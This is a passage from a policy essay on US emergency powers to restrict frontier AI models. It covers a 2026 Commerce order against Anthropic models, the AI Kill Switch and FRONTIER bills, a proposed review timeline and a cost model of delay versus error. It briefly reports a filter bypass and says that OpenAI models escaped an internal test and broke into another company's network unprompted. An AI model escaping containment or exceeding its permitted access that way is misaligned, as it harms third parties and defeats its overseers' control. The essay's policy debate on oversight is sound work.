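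The second safeguard would have ruled out the June order even if the danger was real, because Amazon found the bypass and the framework does not count a tester with a financial interest in the developer as independent. An emergency power has to let officials act on accurate tips from interested parties. The first safeguard does this better, since officials can act on any tip and then have to persuade a judge.

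Some critics distrust the source of these proposals. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the company would be accused of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance, and Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes that accusation. Anthropic's framework exempts developers that earn less than $500 million a year from AI and spend less than $1 billion on AI research. The rules would therefore cover only Anthropic's larger rivals, which may be less prepared for them than Anthropic is. But a limit on how long an agency can act without a court protects every developer equally.

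Writers with different politics also want Congress to act. Rozenshtein argued that if Washington means to switch frontier models on and off, it needs meaningful standards and a defined process. Frazier (2026), at the libertarian Cato Institute, judged the order in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* against four principles: officials should publish the rules, announce them in advance, stay within clear legal authority and treat like cases alike. He observed that the last principle required Commerce to write to other developers too.

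Progressive groups are more willing to let the executive restrict AI models. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that the June action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. It warns of secret favouritism, such as officials giving one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and refusing the other's. The Brennan Center wants Congress to fund an independent authority to test models.

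### The two bills of July 2026

The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Sen. Schiff's office recounts that in July, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into another company's network without instructions to do so. Members of Congress were already concerned about an official with too few checks on their power, and now they also had a case of an AI model out of control. Three of the four House members who had questioned Lutnick in June sponsored or cosponsored bills in July.

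Ted Lieu proposed the *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) to give the government "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models" (Office of Rep. Lieu, *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*). If the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that a serious incident had occurred, such as a loss of control, the Secretary could order the developer to take proportionate action, up to a shutdown. The developer would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, while the order stayed in force. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The developer could then go to the D.C. Circuit.

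The bill sets many deadlines for the company and few for the government. The Secretary must report to Congress but has no deadline, does not have to give the developer the facts, and can leave the order in place indefinitely. The Secretary would exercise this power through the department's cybersecurity agency, which had lost a third of its staff, according to the Brennan Center.

Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan backed a more careful bill, introduced on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", roughly a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Every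 order would have to describe the danger and state what would lift it. The main deadlines are these:

- The Secretary gives notice and a chance to fix the problem first, or explains in writing why the danger was too close for that.
- The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request, show the developer all the information behind the order and carry the burden of proof.
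- This provisional order ends after 45 days at most. The Secretary can follow it with a final order lasting 90 days, and can renew that only on a new finding about the current facts.
- The developer can apply to have the order lifted at any time and must get an answer within 14 days.
- Congressional committees get a copy within three days.

The bill would give developers much more procedural protection than export law does, but no court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on a claim that the Act itself is unconstitutional. The Secretary would choose the hearing officer. The bill would require publication only of final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, so a provisional order could stay unpublished the whole time it was in force. The hearing clause has no exception for classified evidence, so an official with an intercepted message would have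 to show it to the company, leave it out of the case or use another law.

The government might easily avoid section 8 by using another law. The bill makes section 8 the exclusive means of restricting a model, even for the President, but only where imminent catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the reason. Lutnick's stated reason in June was diversion to foreign military intelligence. A later Secretary could give the same reason and keep using private letters.

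*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, raises the concern that the power might go unused when it is needed. The bill does not require the Secretary to act on a report, gives officials no power to demand documents, and puts the work under an official with no fixed term and no budget. Licensed evaluators would have to refer an imminent danger to Commerce within 72 hours, but only about five developers are large enough to need an evaluator.

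In August Suhas Subramanyam, a backer of the FRONTIER Act, wanted a committee to vote on the bill in September and hoped to add rules on containing models during tests (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By 16 September members were still urging House leaders to act (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*).

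### Why officials might resist a fixed procedure

Amodei wants a statute, but he argues that a law written in 2023 or 2024 might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the most serious risks, because nobody knew what form they would take. By the same reasoning, a list of grounds written in 2026 could be out of date by 2028. Experts also disagree about how serious a given bypass is, and Anthropic concedes that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on one. Officials may act too late if they must first prove a risk of 50 deaths, and may not act at all if they must satisfy a judge.

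Short deadlines may also reduce the government's leverage, because a developer that knows an order will face review in two days and end in two weeks may prefer to argue instead of fixing or withdrawing its product.

These are good reasons to give officials wide discretion over what counts as dangerous, but much weaker reasons to let them give no explanation or keep an order in place indefinitely. A sensible procedure would therefore allow broad grounds for an order but set strict time limits. This also suits the evidence, which is thin when an order is first issued and should improve quickly.

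### The clock

Commerce could follow most of this procedure without Congress, since the export regulations don't stop the Secretary from putting reasons and an end date in a letter. Congress would need to pass a statute only to create a reviewer who could overrule the Secretary.

1. At issue: the order names its legal basis, gives one page of reasons and restricts as little as will meet the danger.
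2. Within 24 hours: the company gets a technical summary.
3. Within 48 hours: a neutral reviewer with a security clearance rules on whether the order can stand for now. Either side can ask for up to five days if testing needs longer.
4. Within 72 hours: the agency makes a public statement.
5. After 14 days: the order ends unless the agency renews it with fresh reasons.

The page of reasons should state the fact that prompted the order, why the order could not wait, and what would lift it. Writing the page takes perhaps an hour. An official who can't spare the hour can give the order by telephone and send the page that night. Government lawyers may object more than the officials do, because a court that applies *Chenery* will hold the agency to the reasons on the page. The agency can still issue a new order if it finds better grounds, but it will have to do so openly.

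Scope is harder to settle on the first night. The Kill Switch Act lists steps short of a shutdown, including slowing a model, disabling one ability, suspending particular accounts and moving users to an earlier version. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary restrict a model only for as long as it lacks a stated safeguard, so the developer would know how to end the order. Security officials will object that a narrow order stops only the attack already demonstrated. That may justify a broad order for the first two days, but the official should have to defend its breadth again at the review. Scope should be judged by the order's practical effect, since Lutnick's ban on foreigners closed the models to everyone.

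If the evidence is a bypass, the summary should contain the exact prompts and replies, though companies that test each other's products will worry that this could expose whoever reported the flaw. If the evidence is an intercept, the official may have to choose between giving the whole security team a vaguer summary and giving an engineer with a clearance a fuller one. If the agency can't produce either within a day, the reviewer should take that into account, because it is hard to rely on evidence that nobody can summarise.

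The most contentious part of the procedure is the choice of reviewer. A hearing officer picked by the Secretary, as in the FRONTIER Act, would be quick but hardly neutral. A board like the NTSB would have technical staff, but a President could remove its members because, according to the Canary Institute's post, the Supreme Court had just ended agency officials' protections against dismissal. A board without a statute is even weaker. In January 2025, the administration dissolved the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks, by memo while the board was examining a breach of telephone networks. A federal judge is harder to remove but needs technical help. The best arrangement is probably an on-call judge assisted by a small panel of engineers who already hold clearances.

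The White House would object that this hands a national security decision to people who don't answer to the President. Narrowing what the reviewer decides would partly meet that objection. As in emergency aviation appeals, the reviewer would ask only whether lifting the order for now would probably cause serious harm, and would accept the agency's facts unless the company's evidence plainly contradicts them. The review would reduce secrecy only by letting a few more people know the evidence.

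The agency can publish the legal basis on the first day. The statement at 72 hours adds what the danger could do, how severe it is and what users should do. This statement may alert attackers to a weakness, although the sudden disappearance of a popular model will have alerted them anyway. For a restriction the public is less likely to notice, an official could ask the reviewer to approve a delay by certifying specific harm, much as the FBI must for a nondisclosure order. Sometimes the company will object to publication, because a published finding that its product is dangerous can hurt it more than the restriction does.

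An adversary may use an order's expiry date to decide when to try again. If orders expired after 14 days and the danger lasted longer, the agency could renew an order once by giving new written reasons, and after that only with the reviewer's agreement. The FRONTIER Act has a useful rule against renewing by habit, which forbids a second provisional order on the same conduct unless the facts are materially different.

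### What delay and mistakes cost

An invented example helps compare the choices. An official hears one evening that strangers can use a chatbot to shut down hospital computers. The report is true with probability *p*. If it is true, each hour the model stays online does $5 million of harm. If it is false, each hour of a ban costs the developer and its users $2 million. The example assumes that a justified ban costs nothing and that the problem disappears after 432 hours, or 18 days, which is how long the June order lasted.

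If the official leaves the model online during a 72-hour hearing, the expected cost is 72 × $5 million × *p*, or $360 million × *p*. A ban that a reviewer checks at 48 hours has an expected cost of 48 × $2 million × (1 − *p*), or $96 million × (1 − *p*). A 432-hour ban with no review has an expected cost of $864 million × (1 − *p*).

These figures assume that the hearing or review always reaches the right answer. In the lower half of the table, the reviewer is instead wrong one time in ten, and each mistake lasts until hour 432.

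| Chance the danger is real | Reviewer | Hearing first, 72 hours | Ban, review at 48 hours | Ban, no review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Always right | $72m | $76.8m | $691.2m |
| 0.5 | Always right | $180m | $48m | $432m |
| 0.9 | Always right | $324m | $9.6m | $86.4m |
| 0.2 | Wrong 1 time in 10 | $165.6m | $176.6m | $691.2m |
| 0.5 | Wrong 1 time in 10 | $306m | $182.4m | $432m |
| 0.9 | Wrong 1 time in 10 | $493.2m | $190.1m | $86.4m |

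With a perfect reviewer, hearing the company first costs the same as acting first and holding the review afterwards when *p* is 96/456, or about 0.21. The official should hear the company first if *p* is lower and act first if it is higher. Reviewer error raises this threshold only to about 0.22, but the size of the harm changes it a great deal. If the danger would do $50 million of harm an hour, acting first is cheaper whenever *p* is above 0.03. If the harm is close to zero, as when the Pentagon tests every new version of a model before installing it, hearing first is cheaper at almost any value of *p*.

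The length of the hearing also matters. If a six-hour call could settle the question as reliably as a 72-hour hearing, calling first would be the better choice up to a probability of about 0.76. Few calls are that reliable, but one might clear up a simple mistake about something like whether a developer can switch off a model inside a military network.

The last row supports officials who don't want a reviewer. When the danger is very probably real, a reviewer who is wrong one time in ten does more harm by lifting justified bans than good by lifting unjustified ones. But the two kinds of mistake need not be equally common. Suppose the reviewer keeps the ban whenever there is serious doubt, so that only 2 percent of justified bans end early while 20 percent of unjustified ones continue. At *p* = 0.9 the expected cost then falls to $59.5 million, below the $86.4 million for a ban without review.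 So the reviewer should lean towards the government in the first days.

A slower review can also cost less overall if it is more accurate. At *p* = 0.5, a five-day review that is always right costs $120 million, compared with $182.4 million for the two-day review with errors. At *p* = 0.2, the five-day review costs more because it prolongs a ban that is probably mistaken. An extension should therefore depend on somebody having a particular test to run.

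In practice, officials won't know any of these numbers, and harm doesn't arrive at a steady hourly rate. A single attack in the first hour could do all the damage, which strengthens the case for acting first. But that isn't a reason to skip review, because the harm from an unjustified ban keeps growing until somebody checks it.

### The June order on the same clock

Under this procedure, Lutnick would have sent a page of reasons with his letter at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. For Fable 5, he could have written that a trusted company had got past the model's filters. For Mythos 5, he would have needed a different fact, and writing the page would have made him decide which of the concerns reported in the press was his reason.

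It seems Commerce could have issued a narrower order on Fable 5. The model's filters deliberately blocked a "safety margin" of requests that were probably harmless. Commerce could have ordered Anthropic to widen that margin to cover all work on software security until the review. Security defenders would have complained, with some reason, but everyone else would have kept access to the model.

By Saturday evening Anthropic would have had the exact prompts and confirmation that the order was based on the Amazon report. Anthropic could have argued that GPT-5.5 found the same flaws, and the government could have argued that nobody yet knew the technique's limits. The reviewer would have ruled on Sunday. A cautious reviewer would probably have kept the restriction on security work and given the government until Wednesday 17 June to test the technique on harder targets. CAISI, which later tested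 Anthropic's safeguards, could have run those tests.

Under this procedure, the public would have known the legal basis on Friday night and the nature of the danger by Monday evening. The order would have ended on Friday 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, and he would have had to explain why to keep Fable 5 offline for the last four days.

Under this procedure, the government would have had less to bargain with. The promises Anthropic made while its systems were offline, such as earlier access to future models, did not depend on whether the bypass worked. Officials may reasonably want such promises from every developer, but a statute or a contract is a better way to get them than an order about one flaw.

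The process under the FRONTIER Act would have been slower. Congressional committees would have had a copy of the order by 15 June. If Anthropic had applied on the first night to have it lifted, the Secretary would have had until 26 June to answer, and a ruling after a hearing could have come as late as 12 July. During the 18 days the order lasted, no court could have considered whether the evidence supported it. Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 might not have helped either, because the bill's exclusion for information available elsewhere does not apply when the other source is another AI model. Even so, Lutnick would have had to determine, at least provisionally, that the bypass created a material risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, whereas the demonstration Anthropic describes revealed a few minor flaws.
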